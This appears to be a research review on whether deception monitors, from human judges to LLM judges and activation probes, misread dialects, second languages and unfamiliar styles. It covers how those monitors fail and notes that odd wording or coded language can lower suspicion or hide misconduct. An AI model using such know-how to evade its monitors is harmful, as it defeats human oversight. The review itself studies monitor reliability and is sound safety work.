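The evidence that judges become more suspicious is fairly consistent, but the studies disagree about whether judges also become worse at telling lies from truths. Solodukhin's observers were least accurate with beginners. In a study that Palo Alto University summarizes, observers were most accurate with the least proficient speakers, although they were less inclined to believe them than to believe fluent speakers. Castillo and colleagues found no significant difference between Colombians speaking English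 and Spanish in d′, the signal detection measure of how well judges distinguish lies from truths.

The experiment by Akehurst and colleagues is especially relevant to monitors because some of its judges only read text. First, 52 people lied or told the truth about their identity in a mock border interview in English. Half were native speakers from Britain and half were visiting students from various countries. The non-native speakers reported being more nervous and finding it harder to explain their answers, which supports the idea that speaking a second language takes effort.

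In the second part, 128 British students judged the interviews. Each judged either native or non-native speakers, from video with sound, silent video, sound alone or a written transcript. The judges were biased toward believing native speakers but showed no significant bias either way for non-native speakers, although the researchers had predicted that judges would call non-native speakers liars more often than not. The gap between the two groups did not depend significantly on the format, so the study gives no reason to think that using transcripts would narrow it.

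There is a problem with this result. Akehurst and colleagues measured bias with β, an older measure that is related to c by

β = exp(c × d′)

When d′ is zero, β is 1 however suspicious the judge is, even though a β of 1 is supposed to mean no bias. For example, students judged 58% of the Colombians speaking English to be lying, which gives a c of −0.20, but β would be exactly 1 because H and F were equal. The judges of the border interviews could hardly tell lies from truths, with an average d′ of 0.21 for native speakers and −0.20 for non-native speakers, so their β values aren't a reliable measure of how suspicious they were. The comparison between presentation formats is even weaker, because only 16 judges saw each combination of language group and format.

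The d′ results are easier to interpret. On video with sound, judges had a d′ of 0.26 for native speakers and −0.49 for non-native speakers, and the gap was about as large with sound alone. The gap was not significant with silent video or a transcript. Hearing the accent seems to have misled the judges about who was lying. In the Colombian experiment, sound made no significant difference to d′.

### What remains in writing

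If judges suspect second-language speakers mainly because of slow answers and awkward gestures, much of the effect should disappear when a monitor reads only an AI model's text, which has neither cue. The human results would then be a poor guide to how such a monitor judges unusual style, even if they are right about people.

Some signs of a second language do remain in writing, however. Akehurst and colleagues cite research showing that both non-native speakers and liars use simpler, more concrete words and repeat themselves more. A judge who has learned to associate plain, repetitive wording with lying could therefore suspect an honest non-native writer. The false alarm would then come from that learned association, not from the rarity of the style.

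Cultural habits also affect what people say and how they organize it. *Cross-cultural deception detection* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2015) describes eight cultural norms that lead to behavior that looks suspicious to outsiders. Taylor's *Communicating across cultures* gives investigators several examples. Someone from a culture with little small talk may give short answers that seem unforthcoming. Interviewees may also seem evasive when they fall silent out of respect for authority or say yes to spare the interviewer embarrassment.

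Storytelling is perhaps the closest of Taylor's examples to the style of a text, because digressions, unlike nervous gestures, appear in a transcript. Native English speakers usually set the scene briefly and then tell the main events in order. In some other cultures, speakers describe the people involved and their relationships at length, and regard this as part of the story. Listeners used to the shorter form may find such an account rambling and not credible. Taylor doesn't give error rates, and these accounts differ in content as well as style, so the example can't show how often style alone misleads listeners.

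## Do signs of lying mean the same thing in every culture?

A listener can misjudge foreigners without being suspicious of them. Suppose an investigator has learned that liars say little about where things were. If that is true in the investigator's country but not in the speaker's, even a fair-minded investigator will misread the sign.

*Cross-cultural verbal deception*, by Leal, Vrij and colleagues, distinguishes differences between cultures from differences between liars and truth-tellers. In Vrij and Winkel's Dutch research, for example, Surinamese speakers gestured more than white Dutch speakers, but both groups gestured less when lying. A sign of lying is culture-specific only if the gap between liars and truth-tellers differs between cultures, for instance by disappearing or reversing in one of them.

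### Signs that seem to reverse

Taylor and colleagues reported several culture-specific signs of lying in their chapter on cross-cultural deception detection. The table gives Leal and colleagues' summary of two of them. Negations include denials, and spatial detail is information about where people and objects were.

| | Arab | Pakistani | North African | White British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More negations | Lying | Lying | No link | No link |
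| More spatial detail | Truth | Lying | Lying | Truth |

Someone who learned from White British speakers that spatial detail goes with honesty would therefore misread Pakistani and North African speakers. But the groups were small, with about 15 people in each. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes this work as preliminary experiments with 60 people.

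A later and larger study, *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2017), recruited 320 people in North West England, 80 each from Black African, South Asian, White European and White British backgrounds. Each person wrote one true and one invented account in English, either of an experience or of an opinion, and tried to fool a partner. A program then counted certain types of words.

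The researchers expected liars from individualist cultures, which stress personal independence, to distance themselves from a lie by writing "I" less and "he" or "they" more. They thought liars from collectivist cultures, which stress ties to a group, might instead write "I" more to keep other people out of the lie. They also expected lies to lack the details that a true memory normally supplies. Individualists' lies would leave out what the writer saw and felt, and collectivists' lies would leave out who was involved and how they were related.

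Both patterns appeared in accounts of experiences but not in accounts of opinions. In the accounts of experiences, from the Black African group through the South Asian and White European groups to the White British group, liars shifted from "I" toward third-person pronouns and from perceptual details toward social ones. The correlations were only 0.15 to 0.25 in size, and the researchers thought an interviewer would probably struggle to notice such effects. With both kinds of account combined, the pronoun trend was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.041).

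Even a weak reversal could matter to people who judge statements by a checklist. Taylor and colleagues mention scientific content analysis, a method popular with US federal law enforcement and military agencies, which treats first-person, past-tense pronouns as a sign of truth. If their results are right, those pronouns are a sign of lying for some speakers.

### Why no threshold can fix a reversed sign

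An invented example shows how a reversed sign differs from a suspicious judge. An investigator counts spatial details and flags any account with fewer than 10. Among speakers from the familiar group, true accounts average 12 details and lies average 8. A terse group gives 4 fewer details whether lying or not, so its true accounts average 8 and its lies average 4. In a reversed group, true accounts average 8 and lies average 12. In each group, the counts for true accounts and for lies each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.

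| Speakers | Flag if below | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Terse | 10 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Terse | 6 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 6 | 0.07 | 0.31 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reversed | 14 | 0.69 | 0.93 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With the original cut-off of 10, the investigator wrongly flags 69% of truthful speakers in both the terse group and the reversed group. In the terse group, the investigator also catches more liars, as a suspicious judge would. Lowering the cut-off to 6 restores the original rates for that group.

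In the reversed group, false alarms and misses both rise from 31% to 69%. Lowering the cut-off to 6 brings false alarms back down, but then the investigator catches only 7% of liars. Raising it to 14 catches 69% of liars but also flags 93% of truthful speakers. At any cut-off, the investigator flags a larger share of truthful speakers than of liars, so the sign is useful for this group only if the rule is reversed. Yet the investigator appears unbiased at the original cut-off, where c is 0.

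Overall accuracy can hide the problem. If 10% of speakers belong to the reversed group and the rest to the familiar group, and half of each group lie, the investigator is right 65% of the time, compared with 69% for the familiar group alone.

### Same sign, different averages

In the interview experiments, many groups resembled the terse one and none was clearly reversed. Leal and colleagues interviewed 153 pairs of friends (49 British, 48 Chinese and 56 Arab). Truthful pairs had been to a nearby restaurant. Lying pairs had taken £10 and a data stick from a staff member's pigeonhole, as instructed, and used the restaurant as an alibi. Interviewers from the same ethnic group questioned each pair in their own language, and coders worked from English transcripts.

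Truth-tellers gave more details than liars in all three groups, but the British gave more than the others throughout.

| Average number of details | Truthful pairs | Lying pairs |
|---|---|---|
| British | 142 | 95 |
| Chinese | 78 | 61 |
| Arab | 88 | 63 |

On average, British pairs who were lying gave more details than Chinese or Arab pairs who were telling the truth. Suppose a judge flags any pair that gives fewer than 118 details, which is halfway between the averages for lying and truthful British pairs. If the counts follow bell curves with the reported spreads, the judge would wrongly flag about 33% of truthful British pairs and 94% of truthful Chinese pairs. A cut-off of 69 for Chinese pairs would reduce their false alarms to about 37% and still catch about 61% of the liars. A separate threshold helps here because liars gave fewer details than truth-tellers in both groups.

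Of the 16 verbal signs that Leal and colleagues examined, 12 differed between cultures and only five between liars and truth-tellers. Interruptions between partners came closest to having opposite meanings across cultures. Lying British pairs interrupted each other about twice as often as truthful ones (9.2 times against 4.6), while lying Arab pairs did so less often (2.6 against 4.4), though the Arab difference was not significant. Interruptions were the only one of 15 signs in that part of the analysis whose link with lying differed significantly between groups. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about half the time.

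In *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, Dando, Taylor and Sandham (2023) added a second language to the comparison. They interviewed 48 British people who spoke only English and 88 Indian students whose first language was Hindi. About half of the Indian students did the interview in Hindi and the rest in English. Truthful participants had spent about 15 minutes in a café with a researcher. Liars, who had forged a signature and taken £5 from a wallet, pretended to have been in the café.

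| Averages (truthful / lying) | Hindi | English as second language | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event details | 71 / 24 | 66 / 23 | 63 / 27 |
| Complications | 5.4 / 3.1 | 6.1 / 1.2 | 6.3 / 2.0 |
| Verifiable sources | 5.9 / 2.3 | 6.5 / 4.1 | 5.9 / 1.6 |
| Plausibility (1 to 7) | 4.35 / 3.82 | 3.90 / 3.09 | 5.22 / 2.92 |

Complications are details that a speaker volunteers and that make a story less simple. Verifiable sources are people or records that an investigator could check. Each sign differed between liars and truth-tellers in the same direction in every group. But liars speaking English as a second language mentioned far more verifiable sources than British liars did. A cut-off of about 3.7 sources, halfway between the averages for British liars and British truth-tellers, would classify more than half of the second-language liars as truthful.

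The plausibility ratings are especially relevant to monitors because they came from British coders who only read transcripts. The coders rated truthful British accounts 2.3 points higher than British lies, but the gap was 0.8 points for Indians speaking English and 0.5 for those speaking Hindi. They found truthful Indians less plausible than truthful British people, even though the Indians gave at least as many details. They also found liars who spoke Hindi more plausible than British liars. The coders seem to have had more trouble telling truth from lies in the Indian accounts, rather than being more suspicious of Indians in general. Accents and gestures can't explain this pattern.

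The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of style. The accounts differed in content, the Hindi ones were translated, and one interviewer questioned all the Indians while another questioned all the British. The Indian students also used English every day, so people with weaker English might show a different pattern.

### Arabic speakers judged by Arabic speakers

If signs of lying vary between cultures, people should detect lies more accurately in compatriots than in foreigners. Papantoniou and colleagues list three studies in which accuracy was 54% to 59% within a culture and 49% to 51% across cultures. In one, which used computer messages between Spanish and American participants, accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. Such a drop could occur because a sign of lying means the opposite in the other culture, but also because the sign is absent there or hard for outsiders to read.

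Judges from the same culture still make mistakes. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024) showed each of 217 native Arabic speakers an interview in Arabic with one of two Libyan men. Both men had witnessed an argument in which a laptop was badly damaged, and the researchers had offered them money to withhold information. One did so and the other told the truth. Of the people who watched the truthful man, 79% believed him, and of those who watched the liar, 47% recognized that he was lying. This hit rate (H = 0.47) and false-alarm rate (F = 0.21) give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.73 and a bias (c) of 0.44, which means these judges were fairly trusting.

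About half of the observers were told to rate how detailed the account was on a scale from 1 to 10, and to treat a score of 5 or less as a sign of lying. The liar had given 17 details about the event and the truthful man 41. The observers noticed the difference, rating the liar's account 6.0 on average and the truthful man's 7.1. But the cut-off was too low to flag the liar's average score, so the instruction steered many observers toward believing him.

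The researchers report that the instruction reduced accuracy in detecting the liar from 43% to 23%. Those percentages correspond to 48 and 26 observers, which add up to 74, the number who judged a speaker to be lying across both interviews. The percentages therefore show that the instruction made observers more trusting, but not how many recognized the liar. The experiment also can't show whether sharing a culture helped, because it had only one liar and one truthful speaker, and no foreign judges for comparison.

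### Have the reversals held up?

None of these experiments has firmly replicated a reversal. Leal and colleagues found more spatial detail in true accounts in all three of their groups, although the difference was not significant among Arabs. That agrees with Taylor's earlier results for British and Arab speakers, but it doesn't test the reversal because the study had no Pakistani or North African participants.

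Tache, Warmelink and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the pronoun pattern in *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods*. They interviewed 132 students from many countries about their next trip home, and half lied about their plans. All the students spoke English as a second language. Neither lying nor culture affected how often students said "I". Students from collectivist countries said "we" less than those from individualist countries, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

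In a second experiment, 113 people carried exam papers across campus and then explained themselves by drawing a sketch and building a timeline. Lying again made no difference. People who scored high on vertical collectivism, which stresses family duty and sacrifice, included fewer objects in both tasks and fewer details about people in their timelines. Missing data left only 96 sketches and 75 timelines to analyze.

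These null results don't refute the 2017 study, which found its pronoun pattern in written stories about past experiences. Tache and colleagues' first experiment used spoken plans, and its sample was too small to reliably detect such weak effects. The results do cast doubt on how researchers define culture, because a country's published individualism score barely correlated with its citizens' own answers about their values. The strongest correlation was 0.20.

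Findings about emotion also conflict. In the 2017 study, liars in every group used more positive and fewer negative words, mainly when lying about opinions. CREST, a British research center on security threats, describes doctoral research on future plans in which only liars from collectivist backgrounds used more words when talking about negative emotions and fewer when talking about positive ones.

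The amount of detail is a more consistent sign across cultures. In *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) report that truth-tellers also gave more details than liars in Arab, Chinese, Russian and South Korean samples. But Tache and colleagues cite a Russian sample in which this sign didn't work. Liars' habits might explain some exceptions. For *The relationship between Japanese adults' age and self-reported verbal strategies when lying*, Tabata and Vrij (2023) asked 153 Japanese adults how they lie, and 11 of the 13 strategies matched Western reports. One that didn't was adding irrelevant details, which would raise the count of details in a lie.

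Apparent reversals may also be noise. If a sign has no real connection with lying in any of four groups, each group's result is equally likely to point either way. The sign will then seem to reverse between groups seven times in eight, although often not by a significant amount.

Many written signs are probably this weak. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected German and English arguments from people who either believed what they wrote or didn't. Common signs of lying had almost no correlation with lying. In other English datasets, some signs did correlate with lying, but only weakly, and the signs differed between datasets. If signs vary this much between sets of English texts, a difference between a Pakistani and a British sample might not be cultural.

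Cultural differences also cause problems for text classifiers that detect lies. Papantoniou and colleagues tested such classifiers on 11 datasets from six countries. They found some indication that the link between lying and the use of pronouns and emotional words differs across cultures, but they found no single method that suited all of them. Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers did better on the culture they were trained on than on another.

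None of this evidence tests style alone, because liars and truth-tellers chose what to say as well as how to say it, and spatial detail is as much content as style. The evidence is a reason to check whether a sign of lying reverses for an AI monitor, but it doesn't establish that this happens. Running the monitor only on harmless text in the unfamiliar style would not be enough. In the invented example, the terse and reversed groups both have a 69% false-alarm rate, so cases of real lying are needed to tell which group a new threshold could help.

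## Do language models judge familiar wording more kindly?

We can measure exactly how unfamiliar a text is to a language model, which we can't do for a human listener. Before each token in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most of the studies below report a text's log-probability as the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came.

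Two ways of agreeing to a request show the scale. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Reply | Probability of each word | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes of course | 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | −0.61 | 1.8 |
| Aye right gladly | 0.01, 0.02, 0.5 | −3.07 | 21.5 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability. A perplexity of 21.5 means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 21.5 equally likely words each time. The two replies mean the same thing, so a monitor that trusted the second one less would be reacting to style.

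Most of the relevant research is about LLM judges, which are language models that grade the quality of other models' answers. A prompted monitor is the same kind of system given a different question, so these studies can show whether odd wording lowers a model's rating of a text. Whether a lower rating also leads a monitor to flag the text as misbehavior needs separate evidence.

### Do judges like their own text or predictable text?

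LLM judges often rate their own answers higher than others do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity is the reason. They measured this self-preference in eight models and found a high level in GPT-4. The models gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity (text that was predictable to the model), whether or not they had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. A judge with this preference would also give lower ratings to any unfamiliar style.

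Later work found less self-preference than earlier studies had reported. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes pick the wrong one, and if that answer is its own, the mistake looks like bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and estimated this effect from judgments in which neither answer was the judge's own. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

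Familiarity also doesn't explain all of the remainder. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) sorted texts into quarters by how predictable nine judges found them. If predictability were the whole cause, self-preference should have disappeared within each quarter. In the most predictable quarter, self-preference clearly remained on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (where 1 means no self-preference), but had nearly vanished on a health benchmark, with a ratio of 1.03. Texts within a quarter still differ somewhat in predictability, and the other quarters contained too few of the judges' own texts to be informative.

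A judge may also favor text because it is labeled as the judge's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing the stated author shifted scores even when the text stayed the same, so familiar wording can't explain the shift. But naming the author had little effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

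### The same text, different judges

Better evidence for an effect of familiarity comes from showing the same text to judges that find it more or less predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of openly available models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. One judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family but none of its own.

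Awuni and colleagues measured favoritism by comparing how much different judges supported the same answers. Across four model families, answers got an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. The gap was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing a single judge's support for different families' answers mixes bias with quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. By that measure, Qwen looks strongly biased (a gap of 16 points) and Yi not at all.

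Judges gave text from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token and other text −1.38, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25 for a typical token. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the coefficient for family membership fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Family membership raised the odds of support by about 35% before the adjustment and about 12% after it.

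The 61% is not the share of favoritism caused by familiarity, because something else could make a text both more predictable to a judge and more appealing to it. Coefficients in this kind of model can also change for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added, and the predictability figures cover only the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, the judges read identical answers, so the study comes close to testing familiarity alone. It tests unfamiliar style less directly, since every answer was written in a chatbot's ordinary English.

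### More predictable writing, much the same taste

Training a model to be an assistant tends to make its writing more predictable. If the same training also made the model prefer predictable writing, it would judge unusual styles more harshly after each stage of training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, by having the models write and judge short stories at each stage.

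As expected, the trained models' stories were less surprising per token than those of the untrained versions, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, as measured with a model from the other family. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

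Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Making a model choose its words more randomly made its stories less predictable but also worse. In one, a river that "hasn't existed for centuries" appears on a map, and the story is inconsistent about why. The researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. A judge that marks down surprising text may therefore be responding to a real flaw, so researchers who want a fair test of style have to show that the odd text is otherwise as good.

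### Foreign languages

Another language is a more extreme kind of unfamiliar wording. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges multiple-choice questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. One answer was in English and the other was in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges to ignore the language. Most judges still favored English answers, right or wrong, when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, some still favored English, while one almost always favored the answer in the question's language.

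Perplexity explained only part of this. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still leaned toward English. The unexplained part was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

That unexplained part may not be prejudice. In a related test where both answers were in the same language, two of the judges did little better than chance on Yoruba and Swahili. A judge that can't follow a Yoruba answer might choose the English one just because it can assess the English. The perplexity measurements were also noisy, because Zhou and colleagues had another model rewrite each answer to fit the judge's usual phrasing before they measured it. Such noise makes familiarity look less important than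 it is.

### How these results fit together

A constant taste for predictable text is enough to produce favoritism, so Awuni's finding that familiarity goes with favoritism is consistent with the finding that judges' taste hardly changes during training. Before training, the OLMo-2 judge favored the more predictable story by about 5.7 percentage points for each unit of log-probability per token. At that rate, text that was 0.69 units more predictable would have an advantage of about 4 points (0.057 × 0.69 = 0.039), even if training never changed the judge's taste. This is only an illustration, because the estimate for OLMo-2 is imprecise and Zephyr's judges leaned slightly the other way.

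The two studies also measured different things, since Awuni's judges read text by related models, while the OLMo-2 and Zephyr judges read only each other's stories. Text by a related model may be familiar to a judge because both models learned from similar data before being trained as assistants.

The language results fit too, because a Yoruba answer differs from an English one in more than predictability. The judge may understand Yoruba less well, or may have learned to associate it with worse answers. Models may overrate predictable text, as Wataoka originally observed, but that need not explain every similar preference. Familiarity seems to be one influence among several, and in these studies it usually shifts a judge's choices by a few percentage points.

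### Dialect

The styles a monitor is likely to encounter are more like dialects than foreign languages. Two studies rewrote the same message in different dialects, which comes fairly close to changing only the style.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers in place of human raters so that developers can train other models on the scores. The researchers used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American Language, also called African American Vernacular English. On average, the reward models identified the better answer about 78% of the time in mainstream English and 74% in the translation.

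This drop is a sign that the judge became worse at telling the better answer from the worse one. Both answers were in the dialect, so a general bias against it would have lowered both scores and left the choice unchanged. For a choice between two options, d′ is √2 × z(accuracy), so the average drop in accuracy corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 1.09 to 0.91. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, and a reward model preferred the answer that refused. When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model preferred the answer that gave the number, which would count as a miss for a monitor.

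The reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores overall, as they would if they judged unfamiliar wording more harshly. But this result didn't hold up on 2,365 pairs written by people, where six reward models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American Language version, and two showed no significant preference. The software's translations may have sounded artificial, since people who evaluated part of the method rated its naturalness only 3 out of 5. The models may have been reacting to that rather than to the dialect. However, the pairs written by people were mostly tweets with no prompt, a format that reward models are rarely given.

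*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 2,019 of those human-written pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and aggression. Even when they saw one tweet at a time, they gave the African American Language versions worse ratings on average for almost every trait. The differences were mostly small to moderate, and the largest were for seeming inarticulate, incoherent or unsophisticated. Reward models had shown no consistent preference on the same tweets, so the bias depends on what a model has to judge as well as on the text.

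Showing both versions side by side generally made the differences larger. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size grew by 52%. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

### Monitors that read one text at a time

Most monitors score each text separately, so the smaller effects found when texts are scored one at a time are the better guide to them. But even a small rise in the average score can greatly increase the share of harmless texts that set off an alarm, because the alarm threshold is usually far above the average score for harmless text. The table shows this for scores that follow a bell curve, using invented shifts measured in standard deviations.

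| Shift in harmless scores | False alarms if normally 1% | False alarms if normally 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 0.26% |
| 0.6 | 4.2% | 0.64% |

A given shift multiplies false alarms more when the threshold is stricter. Kondapally and colleagues' effect sizes can't be put directly into this table because they are scaled by the spread of differences within pairs, not the spread of scores. They also concern traits rather than misconduct.

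Some monitors may compare texts without anyone intending it. For instance, a prompt might include an ordinary-sounding answer as an example of harmless behavior, or a reviewing model might have to pick the most suspicious of several texts. If side-by-side comparison works the same way in these cases, it would make a dialect stand out more.

### From a low opinion to an accusation

A teacher can give an awkward essay a low mark without suspecting the student of cheating. Calling a tweet rude or aggressive is closer to an accusation than calling an answer worse, but it still doesn't accuse the writer of lying.

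One way to test the step is to see whether a model treats requests in a dialect as more dangerous. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on race, religion, politics and gender. The instruction was in plain English, African American Language or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Nearly all the failures were soft refusals, in which the model evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. There were 95 with plain English, 116 with African American Language and 16 with Singlish. When a user wrote in plain English but said he was a Black man, there were 630.

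Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a way around the model's safeguards. For African American Language, that is true only in comparison with stating one's race, since plain English produced slightly fewer soft refusals than the dialect did. The results don't suggest that rarer wording generally makes a model more wary. The test is a limited guide to monitors because Gemma was answering users, not assessing them, and a request for the full prompt may reflect confusion more than suspicion.

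Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, came closer by asking 13 models whether users' requests were safe. One set had 194 requests that mentioned slang or events too recent for most of the models to know. The researchers looked up how common each request's rarest word was in a large collection of web text, then added a short explanation of the unfamiliar term. The rarer that rarest word was, the more often the explanation changed a model's verdict.

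The explanations also made the verdicts more accurate, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. As in the translation test suggested earlier, some errors on rare wording therefore probably come from not understanding it. The study doesn't show that rare words attract more "unsafe" verdicts, because it reports how often verdicts changed with word frequency but not the direction of the change.

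A judge can also misunderstand text that uses familiar words. One request used the basketball player LeBron James's first name as a sexual euphemism. The name is common online but this meaning isn't, and explaining the meaning changed 38% of the verdicts. Coded language like this could hide misconduct.

If a monitor has learned to associate a style with harm, telling it not to may have little effect. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", the models changed only about 5% of their verdicts in one set of requests, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Removing the definition hardly affected accuracy. The models adapted more than twice as well when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with two numbered categories, so the models could understand the new rules but tended to fall back on what they had learned about safety. The experiment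 changed rules about content, not style, but Zhou's judges favored English even after being told to ignore language.

Changing the question can reverse a model's reaction to strange text. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, one Zephyr judge picked an intact story over a scrambled copy 88% of the time when asked which was better, but picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time when asked which was more creative. So if a model prefers familiar text when judging quality, we can't infer from that how it would answer a question about deception.

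### When predictable writing looks guilty

Many detectors of AI-written text treat familiar wording as suspicious. Language models tend to write predictable text, so a detector can flag text with low perplexity.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The same detectors were almost perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

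The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues suggest that detectors penalize writers with a limited range of expression, who tend to choose common words and simple phrases. Although these second-language speakers were in one sense unfamiliar to the detectors, their wording was too familiar. A monitor that treated low log-probability as suspicious would have made the opposite mistake by being more lenient toward them.

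The comparison doesn't isolate second-language style, since the two groups also differed in age, country and essay task. *GPT detectors* dates from 2023, and detectors have changed since. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) revisited the question in Czech, using 450 essays by non-native speakers and 450 of similar length by native-speaking children. It tests whether non-native writing has lower perplexity and whether a detector can work without using perplexity. If second-language writers' text has the same perplexity as everyone else's, even a detector that relies on perplexity would not single them out on that basis.

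A misconduct monitor could learn the same association as these detectors. If most of the deceptive examples in its training data were smooth, predictable text from a language model, it might give smooth text higher suspicion scores. An unfamiliar style would then lower the suspicion score, causing missed misconduct instead of false alarms.

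## Do activation probes mistake a manner of speaking for deceit?

An activation probe doesn't read text, but its output can still depend on wording because the watched model computes its activations from the words it processes. Those activations carry information about tone, topic and format as well as honesty.

### How a deception probe works

Much of the research uses two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The first is an instruction-pair probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make one. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person "making statements about the world", then supplies the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The supplied words are the same under both instructions.

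The researcher records the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, a, for each token except the last five of each statement, which could reveal whether the statement is true. A standard method called logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the recordings made under the two instructions. For each token in a new answer, the probe computes

score = w · a + b

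The probe multiplies each number in a token's activations by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score puts the token on the deceptive side of the boundary. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and replies.

The second probe, the role-play probe, works the same way but is trained on short scenes in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

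Averaging a probe's scores over tokens may make the result depend more on manner than on content, because a tone runs through a whole answer while a lie may take up only a few words. Suppose scores are scaled from 0 to 1 and a 50-token answer contains a five-token lie. If each token in the lie scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the answer averages 0.18. A harmless sarcastic answer that scores 0.4 on every token averages 0.40, so any threshold low enough to catch the lie also flags the sarcasm.

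A probe's results also depend on how its threshold is set. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that the code released with the original probes set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the share of role-play lies that the instruction-pair probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The drop implies that the corrected threshold was higher, so the original one allowed more false alarms than intended.

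### Honest answers that set off the alarm

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether these probes detect an intent to deceive or only things that tend to accompany it. They ran both probes on answers that were honest by design. In some tests the model stated falsehoods openly, as a joke or a game. In others it repeated a character's lie without trying to fool anyone. For example, it played an actor rehearsing the part of a student with late homework, and its whole answer was the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

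Every flag in these tests was a false alarm. The table describes the paper's printed example for each test and gives the false-alarm rates.

| Test | Wording of the example | Content of the example | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Exaggerated, ironic | False | 87% to 100% |
| Wrong answers only | Fanciful | False | 87% to 100% |
| Recited line | Plain | A character's lie | 87% to 100% |
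| Medieval peasant | Superstitious, dramatic | False | 4% and 96% |
| Alien | Long-winded, strange | True | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Plain | A character's lie | Below 36% |
| Translation | Spanish | A character's lie | Below 36% |

A test with counterfactual statements also gave false-alarm rates between 87% and 100%. For the medieval peasant, the rate was 4% with the instruction-pair probe and 96% with the role-play probe. The role-play probe raised more false alarms than the instruction-pair probe in every test.

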